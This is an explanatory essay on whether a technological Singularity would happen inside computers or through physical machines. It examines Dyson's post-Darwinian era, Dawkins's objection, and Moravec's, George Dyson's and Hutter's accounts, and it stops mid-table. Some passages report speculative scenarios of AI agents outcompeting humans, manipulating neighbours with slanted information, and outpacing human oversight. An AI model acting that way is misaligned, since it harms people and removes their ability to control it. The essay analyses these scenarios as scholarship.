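# Whether the Singularity Will Happen in Digital Worlds or Through Physical Machines: The Post-Darwinian Argument and Its Critics

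## The question and the terms it depends on

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about where it would happen. The digital-domain thesis is that the decisive competition and change will take place among programs inside computers, and that robots will matter little. The physical-machine thesis is that hardware, energy, experiments and robots will determine the pace and the outcome. Supporters of the digital-domain thesis often borrow from evolutionary biology, arguing that programs vary, multiply and compete as organisms do, but much faster.

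Readers of this debate often confuse Freeman Dyson with his son George. Freeman Dyson, a physicist, wrote of a "post-Darwinian era" of biotechnology and culture, in which the spread of ideas and the transfer of genes replace competition between species as the engine of evolution. George Dyson, a historian, wrote about evolution among programs, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec. It is therefore a mistake to cite Freeman Dyson for the idea of a Singularity inside computers.

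### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that AI will reach at least human level and soon afterwards exceed the most intelligent human. Soon after that, it will be as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. This last step relies on Good's loop. Every step holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to halt the research.

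Chalmers keeps this loop apart from a "speed explosion", which he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still far exceed the human level before reaching a limit.

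The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw the Singularity mainly as a limit on prediction. He argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Answering critics some years later, he denied that anything would become infinite and claimed, more mildly, that progress after that point would be harder to understand than past advances have been. The economist Robin Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping capable people from thinking any further. Vinge kept his intuition but conceded that he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible.

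The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word "singularity" its most popular meaning, accelerating progress. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period when technological change is so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence consists of trend lines. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The forecast depends entirely on this doubling. If each decade runs at double the rate of the one before, ten decades give 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress.

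In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the moderate versions of these ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. If nobody can predict what happens after smarter minds arrive, nobody can extend Kurzweil's curves past that point. And if Good's loop moves progress onto the timescale of transistors, progress will no longer follow those curves. Evidence for one meaning can therefore count against another. Decades of smooth exponential growth, for example, would fit Kurzweil's meaning well but would be hard to square with a sudden explosion.

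### What Darwinian selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to a short list of conditions. In the wording that biologists now prefer, they are:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ in some trait.
- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble other members.
- **Unequal reproduction:** members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring.

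Lewontin stressed how little these conditions require. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, and one divides faster than the other, they are still under selection.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) tested such summaries against awkward cases, and some of his results carry over to software. Variation need not be random. The distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance, so the theory still applies when a human does the selecting. The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. If every individual of type A splits in two each day and every individual of type B splits in two every second day, both types leave two offspring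 per parent, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

Chain letters meet the conditions without any biology. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) studied 33 versions of a letter that promised good luck to those who passed it on and disaster to those who did not. Bennett had collected the letters between 1980 and 1995, when people spread them by photocopier. The versions varied, with 15 titles and 25 names for the supposed original author. They also inherited their text, because a photocopy reproduces its parent, errors included. Bennett, Li and Ma suspect that when a copy became too faint to read, somebody retyped it and introduced new mistakes. In one branch "General Welch", who lost his life, became "Gene Welch", who lost his wife, and "his death" changed to "her death" to keep the sense. A computer comparison of the texts produced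 a nearly perfect family tree.

The letters also reproduced unequally, since a line died out when too many recipients threw the letter away. The evidence for this is less direct, because a collection of 33 surviving letters doesn't show how many copies each version left. But the passages a letter needed to keep circulating did not change, while unfamiliar names changed constantly, and selection would produce that pattern.

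One letter combined details from two separate branches, apparently because its writer had owned a copy from each. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, the passing of genes or ideas between unrelated individuals rather than from parent to offspring. It is common among bacteria and also among programs, since programmers paste in code written by strangers.

The text of a chain letter is a replicator, meaning something that people, cells or machines copy and whose features affect how often they copy it. Genes and programs can also be replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators from "interactors", the entities that interact with their environment as single units and so cause some replicators to be copied more than others. The interactor for a chain letter is the sheet of paper that the recipient gets. For a program, it might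 be a process on a server or a robot that the program controls, so replicators made of code can still compete through physical bodies. Godfrey-Smith adds that selection doesn't require replicators, because offspring don't have to be faithful copies. They need only resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.

These conditions are loose enough that many things meet them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to legal systems and car designs as well as to AI agents. Car designs qualify because cars differ in their engines, follow earlier blueprints and sell in unequal numbers. Calling a process Darwinian describes how it changes but not how much it matters, so the paper's alarm about AI agents rests on a further claim, that these agents could drive human fitness to zero, which no car design could do.

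### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue over digital and physical Singularities are usually arguing about several things at once, and the dispute gets easier to follow once they are apart:

1. Where does the decisive change take place?
2. Is the process there Darwinian?
3. How far does physical machinery limit it?

Even the founding writers on the Singularity differ about where it would happen. Good described an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first leaves out human bodies entirely. Kurzweil expects no distinction between physical and virtual reality after the Singularity, which would eventually make the question meaningless.

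The Singularity could happen in a digital world without being Darwinian. In Good's loop, a single machine could design a single better successor, which could then do the same. Selection would play no part, because there would be no population of rivals. Vinge wrote that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the trials faster still, so on his account the Singularity is a further step away from natural selection. Vinge did think that competition made the Singularity hard to stop, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, but he meant competition between human groups.

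A process that takes place in software still has physical limits. A match between two chess programs happens entirely in software, but it ends if the power fails. Vinge's first three routes all run through computers, and he wrote that all three depend largely on better hardware. He also described how the singularity could fail to happen. Engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, so hardware would stop improving, and there would be very powerful computers but no runaway. He could therefore answer "digital" to the first question and "heavily limited" to the third without contradicting himself.

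The four-year sum shows how much can depend on the third question, because it counts only design time. If each new processor also took six months to manufacture, however fast its designers thought, the design times would still add up to four years. But the total manufacturing time would grow without limit, so the infinite series of generations would no longer fit into any fixed period. Growth would still be extremely fast, but manufacturing time would limit it to one doubling of speed about every six months once design time became negligible.

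AI progress could depend on physical machinery to different degrees. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a case in which better software is enough to keep progress accelerating, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs more chip production as well. The delays grow longer with each case, from the time it takes to train a new model to the time it takes to build a new factory. Software can also be the obstacle, and Chalmers judged in 2010 that the lack of the right algorithms was holding AI back more than the lack of hardware. Vinge considered a more pessimistic possibility, without claiming it was true, that the best software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, and plentiful chips would not produce runaway progress.

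### What different kinds of evidence can settle

An argument can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Chalmers claims only the first for his own reconstruction, which lets a reader see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what follows from denying it. Lewontin made a related complaint in 1970, that biologists had plenty of theory about selection among molecules, populations and species but almost no direct verification of it. We risk the same mistake of theorizing without verifying when we study programs, because they are so easy to describe as evolving.

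Experiments can show that something is possible. Lewontin reports the work of Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA molecules into a mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme, without any living cells. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both took one minute. This showed that selection can happen in a test tube, but Lewontin concluded only that it *could* have happened at the origin of life. Similarly, an experiment with self-copying programs can establish what evolves in a world the experimenter built, but not whether anything similar happens in commercial software.

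That requires observing systems in use, where it is hard to tell selection from luck. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) examined posts that people copied and altered as they spread. Among posts that seldom mutated, a few variants had enormous numbers of copies and most had very few, in the proportions predicted by a simple growth model called the Yule process. In its standard form, that model gives no variant any advantage; some just start earlier or get lucky. Unequal numbers are therefore weak evidence of selection until an observer ties a variant's success to a trait. Such findings can also become outdated. The posts came from a time when Facebook users had to copy and paste, and *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that the "Share" button has since made that unnecessary. Facebook's design change probably removed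 much of the variation.

Measurements of chips, electricity and robots bear most directly on the third question. They show how fast each is improving and which is in short supply, but they are less useful for predicting how long a trend will last. Kurzweil correctly warns that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, but the early part of a curve that later flattens also looks just like an exponential.

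Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the Singularity would come by 2021. Both dates have passed. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Chalmers reports that Kurzweil also gives 2030 for human-level AI, so those two forecasts remain open. A missed date is evidence against the method used to predict it, which in Yudkowsky's case was extrapolating hardware trends. It is much weaker evidence against the proposed mechanism, which could work but take longer than predicted. None of the four forecasts specifies whether the change will come through programs or through machines that act on matter, so even one that comes true on time might not settle that dispute.

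## Freeman Dyson's post-Darwinian era and Richard Dawkins's objection

Freeman Dyson set out his idea of a post-Darwinian era in two essays for general readers. The first, *The Darwinian Interlude* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), was a response to an article by the microbiologist Carl Woese. Dyson (2007) repeated the argument, often word for word, in *Our Biotech Future*, as part of a longer forecast about genetic engineering. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins objected that Dyson had misunderstood Darwin. Much of their disagreement is about whether natural selection stops when genes or ideas pass freely between unrelated individuals, a question that also arises for programs.

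### From shared genes to separate species and back

Woese compared the genomes of microbes to trace their ancestry and found evidence that genes had often passed between ancient lineages, more often the further back he looked. He therefore proposed that the earliest life had no separate species and that cells of many kinds shared their genes, so a useful piece of chemistry that arose in one cell could spread to all of them. Dyson thinks evolution was fast then, because different cells could evolve different parts of the chemistry at the same time, and horizontal transfer could bring the parts together in a single cell.

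Woese called the end of this period the Darwinian threshold, when cells stopped acquiring genes mainly from their neighbours and began to inherit them mainly from their parents. From then on, lines of descent branched like a family tree, and natural selection could act effectively on each line. In Dyson's retelling, a cell slightly more efficient than its neighbours "refused to share", and its descendants became the first species of bacteria. Two more cells later broke away in the same way. One founded the archaea, microbes distinct from bacteria, and the other founded the eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

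Dyson calls the next two or three billion years the Darwinian interlude. By Darwinian evolution he means competition for survival between species that do not interbreed, a much narrower definition than Lewontin's, which requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. He argues that this kind of evolution is slow because an established species changes very little and usually has to die out before a new one can replace it. His evidence is that the basic chemistry of life arose within a few hundred million years and then changed little in the next two billion. The MIT Technology Review essay lists three later innovations that sped evolution up: sex (which Dyson counts as horizontal transfer within a species), multicellular bodies and brains.

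On Dyson's account, the interlude ended about 10,000 years ago, when humans began to dominate and reorganise the living world. Culture then replaced biology as the main driver of change. Ideas spread from person to person and not only from parent to child, and Dyson says cultural evolution is a thousand times faster than Darwinian evolution, though he doesn't show how he arrived at the figure. The last step in his account is genetic engineering. By moving genes from microbes into plants and animals, people have revived the gene sharing of early life, and Dyson expects the boundaries between species to dissolve. In 2005 he wrote that species would no longer exist, but in 2007 he made an exception for humans.

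### A forecast about living things

The future in both essays consists of organisms. Dyson expects gardeners to design roses and orchids with home kits, and children to play biotech games "with real eggs and seeds rather than with images on a screen". The winner might be the child who grows the prickliest cactus. For the wider economy, he imagines plants with silicon leaves that capture sunlight ten times as efficiently as ordinary crops, termites that eat scrapped cars, and trees that turn carbon dioxide into liquid fuel. All of this needs land, sunlight and raw materials, so if the post-Darwinian era belongs on either side of the dispute over the Singularity, it is closer to the physical side, with engineered organisms in place of robots.

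Computers appear in the 2007 essay mainly as a precedent. The mathematician John von Neumann, who developed one of the first programmable computers at Princeton, expected computers to remain large machines in central facilities. They ended up in people's homes, and Dyson predicts the same for biotechnology. He expects it to dominate the fifty years to 2057 as much as computers had dominated the previous fifty. He also expects the rules of open-source programming to spread "from the exchange of software to the exchange of genes". Dyson is describing a practice that moves from programming into biology, whereas the digital-domain thesis has evolution moving from biology into computing.

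Dyson had a clear opportunity to go further in August 2007, when he spoke at a meeting on the nature of life. The transcript, *Life* (2008), by Dyson, Venter and colleagues, shows that he knew about evolution inside computers. He praised the biologist Nils Barricelli, who had simulated evolving creatures on von Neumann's machine, which had a total memory of four kilobytes. Later, Seth Lloyd, a quantum engineer at MIT, suggested that ideas, computations and software matter more than genes at the end of Darwinian evolution. He asked whether Dyson expected genetic information to regain its old dominance. Dyson answered that he did not look very far ahead and that humans would be wise to stay much as they are. He did not take up the point about software, and when he compared analog with digital life in other writing, he favoured analog.

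The others at the meeting also took Dyson's subject to be biotechnology. Craig Venter, who had led one of the efforts to read the human genome, said that the ability to write genetic code would bring "the end of Darwinism". The chemist Robert Shapiro doubted that anyone would make new organisms at home, because specialised laboratories would do the difficult work and sell the results. Dyson replied that Shapiro was thinking like von Neumann. A letter to the New York Review of Books, which had published the 2007 essay, complained that Dyson was using the prestige of science to promise another "technological cure-all".

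### Dawkins's reply

John Brockman, the literary agent who organised the meeting and edits the discussion website Edge, had sent the essay to Dawkins, and read Dawkins's reply aloud after Dyson's talk. Edge's *Life* (2007) prints the reply with a note that Dawkins wrote it hastily and did not intend it for publication, which may account for its tone. Dawkins called Dyson's definition of Darwinian evolution a "schoolboy howler". He wrote that the competition that drives evolution takes place within species, so foxes compete with other foxes to catch rabbits, not with the rabbits themselves. He accepted that extinctions are extremely important in the history of life, and that some kinds of species may be more likely to die out than others, but he denied that this process has driven evolution.

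Dawkins would rather speak of competition between genes than between individual foxes, although he considers that difference small compared with Dyson's mistake. In *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, he calls the body a vehicle because it works to copy the genes, or replicators, inside it. A gene that passes from one bacterium to another changes vehicles but is still a replicator. Dawkins could therefore accept an interlude between two periods of horizontal transfer and still deny that only the interlude was Darwinian, because selection continued throughout. During the interlude, species boundaries limited each gene to competing with others in the same species. Before it, genes competed more widely, as they still do among bacteria, and technology may now allow them to do so again.

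In *Battling giants*, published on Freethought Blogs, the biologist PZ Myers compared both men's claims with Darwin's text. Darwin wrote that the struggle for existence is generally most severe between individuals of the same species, almost as severe between varieties, and next most severe between species of the same genus. Dawkins is closer to this than Dyson is, but Darwin allowed for competition between species. Darwin also thought that new forms arise first and then drive older ones to extinction, whereas Dyson's wording suggests that extinction must come first.

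Dyson's own theory of how life began supports Dawkins's objection. In the 2007 talk he described the first cells as "garbage bags", membranes that held assorted molecules but no genes. When a rainstorm shook one apart, each half inherited roughly the same mixture. One bag happened to make ATP, a molecule very helpful to a cell's metabolism, so bags of that kind became numerous. Dyson calls this stage pre-Darwinian, but the bags varied, the halves resembled the whole they came from, and some kinds left more descendants than others. These are Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, so it was already at work before Dyson's Darwinian era began.

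### What sharing does to selection

A small calculation shows why horizontal transfer and selection can coexist. Suppose that half of a population carries variant A and half carries variant B, and that A-carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that B-carriers leave. If offspring always inherit their parent's variant, A's share after one generation is:

(0.5 × 1.1) ÷ (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 0.55 ÷ 1.05 = 52.4%

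Suppose 20% of the new generation then discard what they inherited and each copy someone chosen at random. Since 52.4% of the people they might copy carry A, 52.4% of the copiers end up with A. The share among the other 80% is still 52.4%, so the total doesn't change. Unbiased copying changes who carries A but doesn't undo the increase that selection produced.

Copying can also favour one variant. Suppose that the same 20% prefer A to B by 1.1 to 1.0, perhaps because A's benefits are visible. Their chance of ending up with A is then (52.4 × 1.1) ÷ (52.4 × 1.1 + 47.6 × 1.0), or 54.8%, and A's share of the whole population becomes:

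0.8 × 52.4% + 0.2 × 54.8% = 52.9%

Selection now acts through both births and choices about whom to copy, and the second adds to the first. Dawkins is therefore right that selection persists when genes or ideas spread horizontally, and such transfer can even strengthen it.

The same numbers support Dyson on a different point. If 20% of each generation copy at random, the chance that an individual's variant has passed only from parent to offspring for ten generations is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A variant's success then depends much less on the success of any one family, or of any one species if copying crosses species boundaries.

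Sharing can also speed evolution up, as Dyson claimed for early life. Suppose one lineage has variant A and another has a different improvement, C, which also raises fitness from 1.0 to 1.1. Without transfer, the two lineages are evenly matched, and neither can have both improvements until the mutation it lacks happens again. With transfer, one cell can acquire both. If the effects multiply, its fitness is 1.21, and its descendants will outcompete both original types. Sharing makes the combination available sooner, but it still becomes common through selection. "A period of separate lineages" would therefore describe Dyson's interlude more accurately than "a period of Darwinian evolution."

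### Small populations and dodos

Dyson defended his view at the meeting and wrote a second answer to Dawkins the next day. Reid (2022), in *Freeman Dyson*, reprints the letter to Dawkins that contains both answers. The first was that species change most when they are new. Dyson claimed that a population's rate of evolution is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a population of 100 would evolve ten times as fast as one of 10,000. The important competition would then be between a small new species that adapts quickly and a large old one that adapts slowly.

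Population genetics does contain a rule of this form, but it describes chance and not adaptation. In the example above, selection raises A's expected share by 2.4 percentage points whatever the size of the population. The actual result varies around that figure because of luck, and the typical size of the variation is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

Here p is A's expected share and N is the number of offspring. With 100 offspring, the typical deviation is about 5 percentage points, twice the gain from selection, and the inferior variant B comes out ahead more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 offspring, the deviation is half a point, and B almost never comes out ahead. Small populations change faster at random, but they are worse at keeping improvements and produce fewer of them, since 10,000 individuals have about a hundred times as many new mutations as 100 do.

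Dyson's claim still has some merit, because a few birds that reach a new island may face strong selection and soon differ from their ancestors. But the new conditions cause much of that change. The birds adapt because some leave more offspring than others, which is selection within a species, as Dawkins said. Myers adds that when an established species seems not to change, selection often keeps it the same by removing individuals that depart from the usual form.

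One of Dyson's favourite examples is also evidence against his view. At the meeting he praised Peter and Rosemary Grant's long study of finches in the Galápagos Islands, where, he said, selection removes about half of the birds almost every year. Venter added that only hard seeds remain in a drought, and the finches with strong beaks survive. Dyson took the study as evidence that the boundaries between species are fluid, but it is at least as good evidence that selection within a population can be strong enough to observe from one year to the next.

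Dyson's second answer, which he considered more to the point, used dodos as an example. Dodo A competes well and has many more grandchildren than Dodo B. A century later human hunters arrive, and the whole species dies out because dodos have lost the ability to fly, so the fitness of both A and B falls to zero. He concluded that selection between species had overridden selection between individuals.

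When Dyson repeated the argument in 2012, the biologist Jerry Coyne replied on his website Why Evolution Is True that whole populations seldom die out in this way. He added that selection between groups is inefficient because groups replace one another far less often than individuals do. He also asked how such selection could explain the speed of cheetahs or the position of a whale's blowhole. This is the strongest part of his reply, because extinction can't build a complex organ by accumulating small improvements among a species' members.

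The dodo example also lacks a comparison. Any selection requires a population in which some members do better than others, and Dyson describes only one species. To show selection between species, he would have to compare many island birds and find that flightless species die out more often than flying ones. That seems plausible, and Dawkins had already allowed for it. He later gave his own example in Prospect's *The descent of Edward Wilson*: the American grey squirrel, which is driving the red squirrel to extinction in Britain. He agrees that some groups outlive others and disputes only that this drives evolution the way the survival of individuals does.

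Selection between groups can change a population under the right conditions. Suppose one group has 80 cooperators and 20 free-riders, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 free-riders. Cooperators leave two offspring each in the first group and one each in the second, and free-riders leave 10% more than the cooperators in their own group.

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
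| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 204 (78.4%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 180 of 312 (57.7%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. The overall rise doesn't last if the groups stay separate, since free-riders continue to spread inside both. Coyne makes the same objection, that a mutant who doesn't cooperate will begin to spread within a cooperative group.

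Biologists still disagree about how often real populations meet these conditions. Myers wrote in 2007 that most population geneticists probably rejected group selection, although he had some sympathy for it himself. The biochemist Larry Moran writes in Sandwalk (2012) that he sees nothing obviously wrong with group selection or with the sorting of species by extinction, but that he is no expert. In *Response to Reviewers of Williams Rule* (2024), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson rejects the claim that selection at higher levels is always weak compared with selection at lower ones. Dyson's general position therefore has some support among biologists, but his definition of Darwinian evolution has much less because it leaves out selection between individuals, which supporters and opponents of group selection both accept.

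### Is cultural evolution Darwinian?

Dyson says that cultural evolution is not Darwinian, because ideas spread horizontally more than by genetic inheritance. Wilson and others disagree. Wilson holds that his theory of selection at several levels applies well beyond genes, and has suggested that it may be the only feasible way to explain human cultural evolution. For example, a custom could spread because groups that follow it grow faster or last longer, as the cooperative group does in the table.

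Dyson's reason isn't sufficient, because selection still works when copying is horizontal. Selection does need copies to resemble their models. If 20% of people in the earlier example ignored everyone else and picked A or B by tossing a coin, A's share would be 0.8 × 52.4% + 0.2 × 50%, or 51.9%, so part of the gain from selection would disappear. If everyone tossed a coin, the share would return to 50% in every generation and nothing could accumulate. Photocopied chain letters easily meet the requirement of resemblance, but a story that each teller reinvents might not.

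People design things on purpose, which is a better reason to doubt that culture is Darwinian. Suppose instead that 20% of people work out for themselves that A is superior and adopt it. A's share rises to 0.8 × 52.4% + 20%, or 61.9%, in one generation. Selection accounts for only about two points of that rise, and reasoning for the rest. If cultural evolution is a thousand times faster than biological evolution, deliberate design may explain more of the difference than horizontal transfer does.

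But design doesn't exclude selection. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that variation need not be random and that a human can do the selecting. Dyson's gardeners would design new roses, keep those they liked and pass the genomes to their neighbours. The roses would vary, the copies would resemble the originals, and popular designs would leave more copies than unpopular ones, so his post-Darwinian gardens would still meet all three of Lewontin's conditions.

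## Arguments that competition moves into computers

Freeman Dyson expected the next stage of evolution to involve engineered organisms, but Hans Moravec, George Dyson and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter expect it to take place inside computers. Moravec begins with robots settling in space, George Dyson with the software that people already use, and Hutter with a future society of artificial minds. All three expect competition to continue inside computers, but they disagree about how much the winners would still depend on people and machines.

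### Moravec's robots turn into software

Moravec is a roboticist, and physical machines come first in his argument. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Robots suit space better than humans do, so they will expand into it and transform what they occupy.
2. As they spread, less and less of their territory will be undeveloped frontier.
3. A robot that can't take new territory can get ahead only by making better use of the matter it already has.
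4. The best use of matter is computation, which keeps improving as components shrink.
5. Competition will therefore turn the inhabited universe into a computer network, or "cyberspace", and physical activity will give way to computation.

The fourth step is the least obvious, and the 1992 essay supports it mainly by analogy with the miniaturisation of computers. Moravec defended it more fully in a 1997 conference paper, *The Senses Have No Future*. In the paper, robots on the frontier compete in a land rush, while those behind it have established neighbours on every side. A robot that understands matter better than its neighbour might take some of the neighbour's space by force, and one that understands minds better might offer useful information, slanted so that the neighbour ends up serving the giver. Moravec thinks the more powerful mind will almost always win. He therefore expects robots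 to turn spare matter, and then their own limbs and sense organs, into computing elements, which they will shrink to fit more in. Eventually, he predicts, their bodies will join into one network, and their minds will move around it as software.

Moravec expects natural selection to continue in cyberspace. He thinks distance, incompatible ways of thinking and deliberate choice will keep some minds separate, and Darwinian evolution will weed out the less effective ones. He also expects cyberspace to become so powerful that it spreads faster than the robots did and overtakes them at the frontier.

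He estimates how much growth is possible without new territory. By his figures, a human brain needs less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, a human with a simulated body and surroundings about 10¹⁸, and a city of a million such humans about 10²⁴. He puts the number of atoms in the solar system at 10⁵⁶. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities, which is far more than the 10²² stars he counts in the visible universe. The estimate covers storage but not the energy needed to run the cities.

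Humans could enter this world by replacing their failing brains with electronics, piece by piece, but Moravec thinks they would do badly there. A human mind needs a sense of having a body. People in a sensory deprivation tank start to hallucinate after about twelve hours. A transferred mind would therefore need a simulated body and things to perceive. A chess program needs neither, because it works directly on a compact mathematical description of the board.

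This difference matters because everyone in Moravec's cyberspace has to earn memory and processing time. Some inhabitants convert raw matter into computers, while others solve engineering problems, arrange deals or act as banks. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. A human mind needs extra memory and processing time because software has to present data to it as familiar objects, such as gold coins for entries in an account, and the mind then has to turn what it sees back into abstract thoughts. Moravec estimates that the simulated body and surroundings take up about 99.9% of a human's storage, so the same memory could hold a thousand bodiless minds.

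Most humans would therefore economise. They might begin by simulating only the details they notice, and then buy more efficient replacements for some of their mental processes from the AIs. Each replacement would make commercial sense, but Moravec says the mind they end up with could no longer be considered human.

This outcome depends on how fierce the competition is. Someone who owned plenty of hardware could rent part of it out and spend the income on a simulated body. A government could also guarantee everyone enough memory for one. Moravec allows that a few humans might survive by selling art with a human flavour, but he doesn't consider property or public support. His argument shows what would happen to humans who had to support themselves by working, not that all human minds would disappear.

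### George Dyson's replicating code

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, George Dyson (1997) thinks that evolution among programs has already begun, so his argument doesn't depend on robots in space. He takes his title from an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler and part of his theory from his father, Freeman Dyson. Freeman Dyson had suggested that replicating molecules arose separately from "garbage bags", primitive cells that had a metabolism but no genes, and later infected them. George Dyson sees the same two parts in computing, where computers supply the metabolism and programs are the replicators.

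His argument has three premises: programs differ, people copy them and combine their parts, and people copy successful code more often than unsuccessful code. He concludes that code evolves, with computers and their users as its hosts.

Most of George Dyson's support comes from the history of computing. Programmers built subroutines out of basic instructions, then languages out of subroutines, and kept the pieces that worked. John Backus, the principal author of the programming language Fortran, said that the success of some programming systems depended on how many machines could run them. Dyson adds that computers also depended on languages, and those tied to dying languages went out of use. In the 1970s, programmers exchanged code on floppy disks, and they borrowed and stole it so freely that he compares them to early cells that had not yet fully separated. Companies failed, he writes,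 but successful code survived them. This exchange of code is close to the gene sharing in his father's account of early life, but George Dyson treats it as part of an evolutionary process rather than an alternative to one.

In Dyson's account, code spreads because somebody finds it useful. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, a review that includes an interview with him, summarises his view as what works survives and what doesn't is deleted. Dyson told the magazine that the internet would stop working almost immediately without the people at their desks. He expected humans and computers to form a collective organism, though he worried that individual humans might become less intelligent within it. Moravec, by contrast, describes a cyberspace in which a human mind is mostly a burden to its owner.

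A program may be useful to someone other than the person whose computer runs it. George Dyson (2012), in *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, names advertising as the main force behind the growth of code, because so many programs exist to deliver an audience to advertisers. He also describes cookies, which websites place on visitors' computers to gather information that companies can sell. A computer virus is a more extreme case, since it can spread while harming the owner of every machine it infects. "Useful to people" therefore covers several kinds of selection, some of which favour programs that most users would rather not have.

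Dyson anticipates the objection that people design and copy software, whereas organisms reproduce themselves. He replies that software corresponds to DNA rather than a whole organism. The cell copies DNA, so a program that relies on a computer and its owner is in much the same position as a gene.

That is a good answer about copying, but it leaves out design. A programmer can find a fault and correct it, whereas no one foresees what a mutation in DNA will do. As with culture, selection can still act on what people design, but it explains less of the improvement.

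By 2012 Dyson was making the bolder claim that the digital universe is "a physical reality" and not a metaphor. By his count, the world had 53 kilobytes of high-speed memory in 1953, when Nils Barricelli ran his first experiments with self-copying numbers. In 2012 the digital universe was growing every second by five trillion bits, about twelve million times the 1953 total. These figures don't show how much of the data consists of replicators, because many files never affect how often anyone copies them.

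Dyson, who later turned to analog systems, also suggested in 2012 that digital organisms make human space travel almost obsolete. He admitted that such organisms may not exist yet, but considered them inevitable and pointed out that they could travel at the speed of light, while rockets have difficulty reaching eleven kilometres per second. But a program can travel by signal only to a place that already has a computer to receive it. A signal would take 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, while a spacecraft moving at eleven kilometres per second would take roughly 115,000 years to deliver the first receiver. Faster spacecraft would shorten the wait, but the first journey to any new place must be physical. Moravec's sequence allows for this, because robots make that journey.

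Dyson also thinks people fail to notice much of what happens inside computers because it happens so fast. He cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered so quickly that an investor who went out for coffee could have missed it.

### Hutter's society of programs

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examines how such differences in speed would affect a whole society. He imagines a virtual world full of intelligent programs, perhaps including copies of human minds. He calls the inhabitants of this world insiders and the ordinary humans watching from the physical world outsiders. He considers this the default form of a Singularity and asks what each group would observe.

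Outsiders would first see a lot of physical activity. Hutter says that real machines in factories would still have to make the computers. Insiders would supply the designs, including those for better factory machines, and humans would contribute less and less because they think too slowly.

The next stage would depend on where the extra computing power came from. In an "inward explosion", insiders rebuild a fixed amount of matter into better computers until they reach "computronium", Hutter's term for the best computer that a given amount of matter can make. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind and eventually be able to measure only crude averages. Even complete recordings might not help them, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Anders Sandberg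 (2018), who studies the long-term future of technology, likewise warns that people can lose control of processes too fast for them to track.

In an "outward explosion", the computers become no more efficient but take up more and more matter, so the outsiders must compete with the insiders for resources. Hutter expects the outsiders to lose and thinks their only option would probably be to flee, until the expansion became too fast to escape. Both kinds of growth are happening now, since manufacturers produce better computers and more of them.

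The insiders' experience depends on how their society uses the extra power:

| Use of the extra computing power | What insiders notice | What outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the whole virtual world equally | The outside world seems to slow down, but life inside feels the same | Events inside become too fast to follow |
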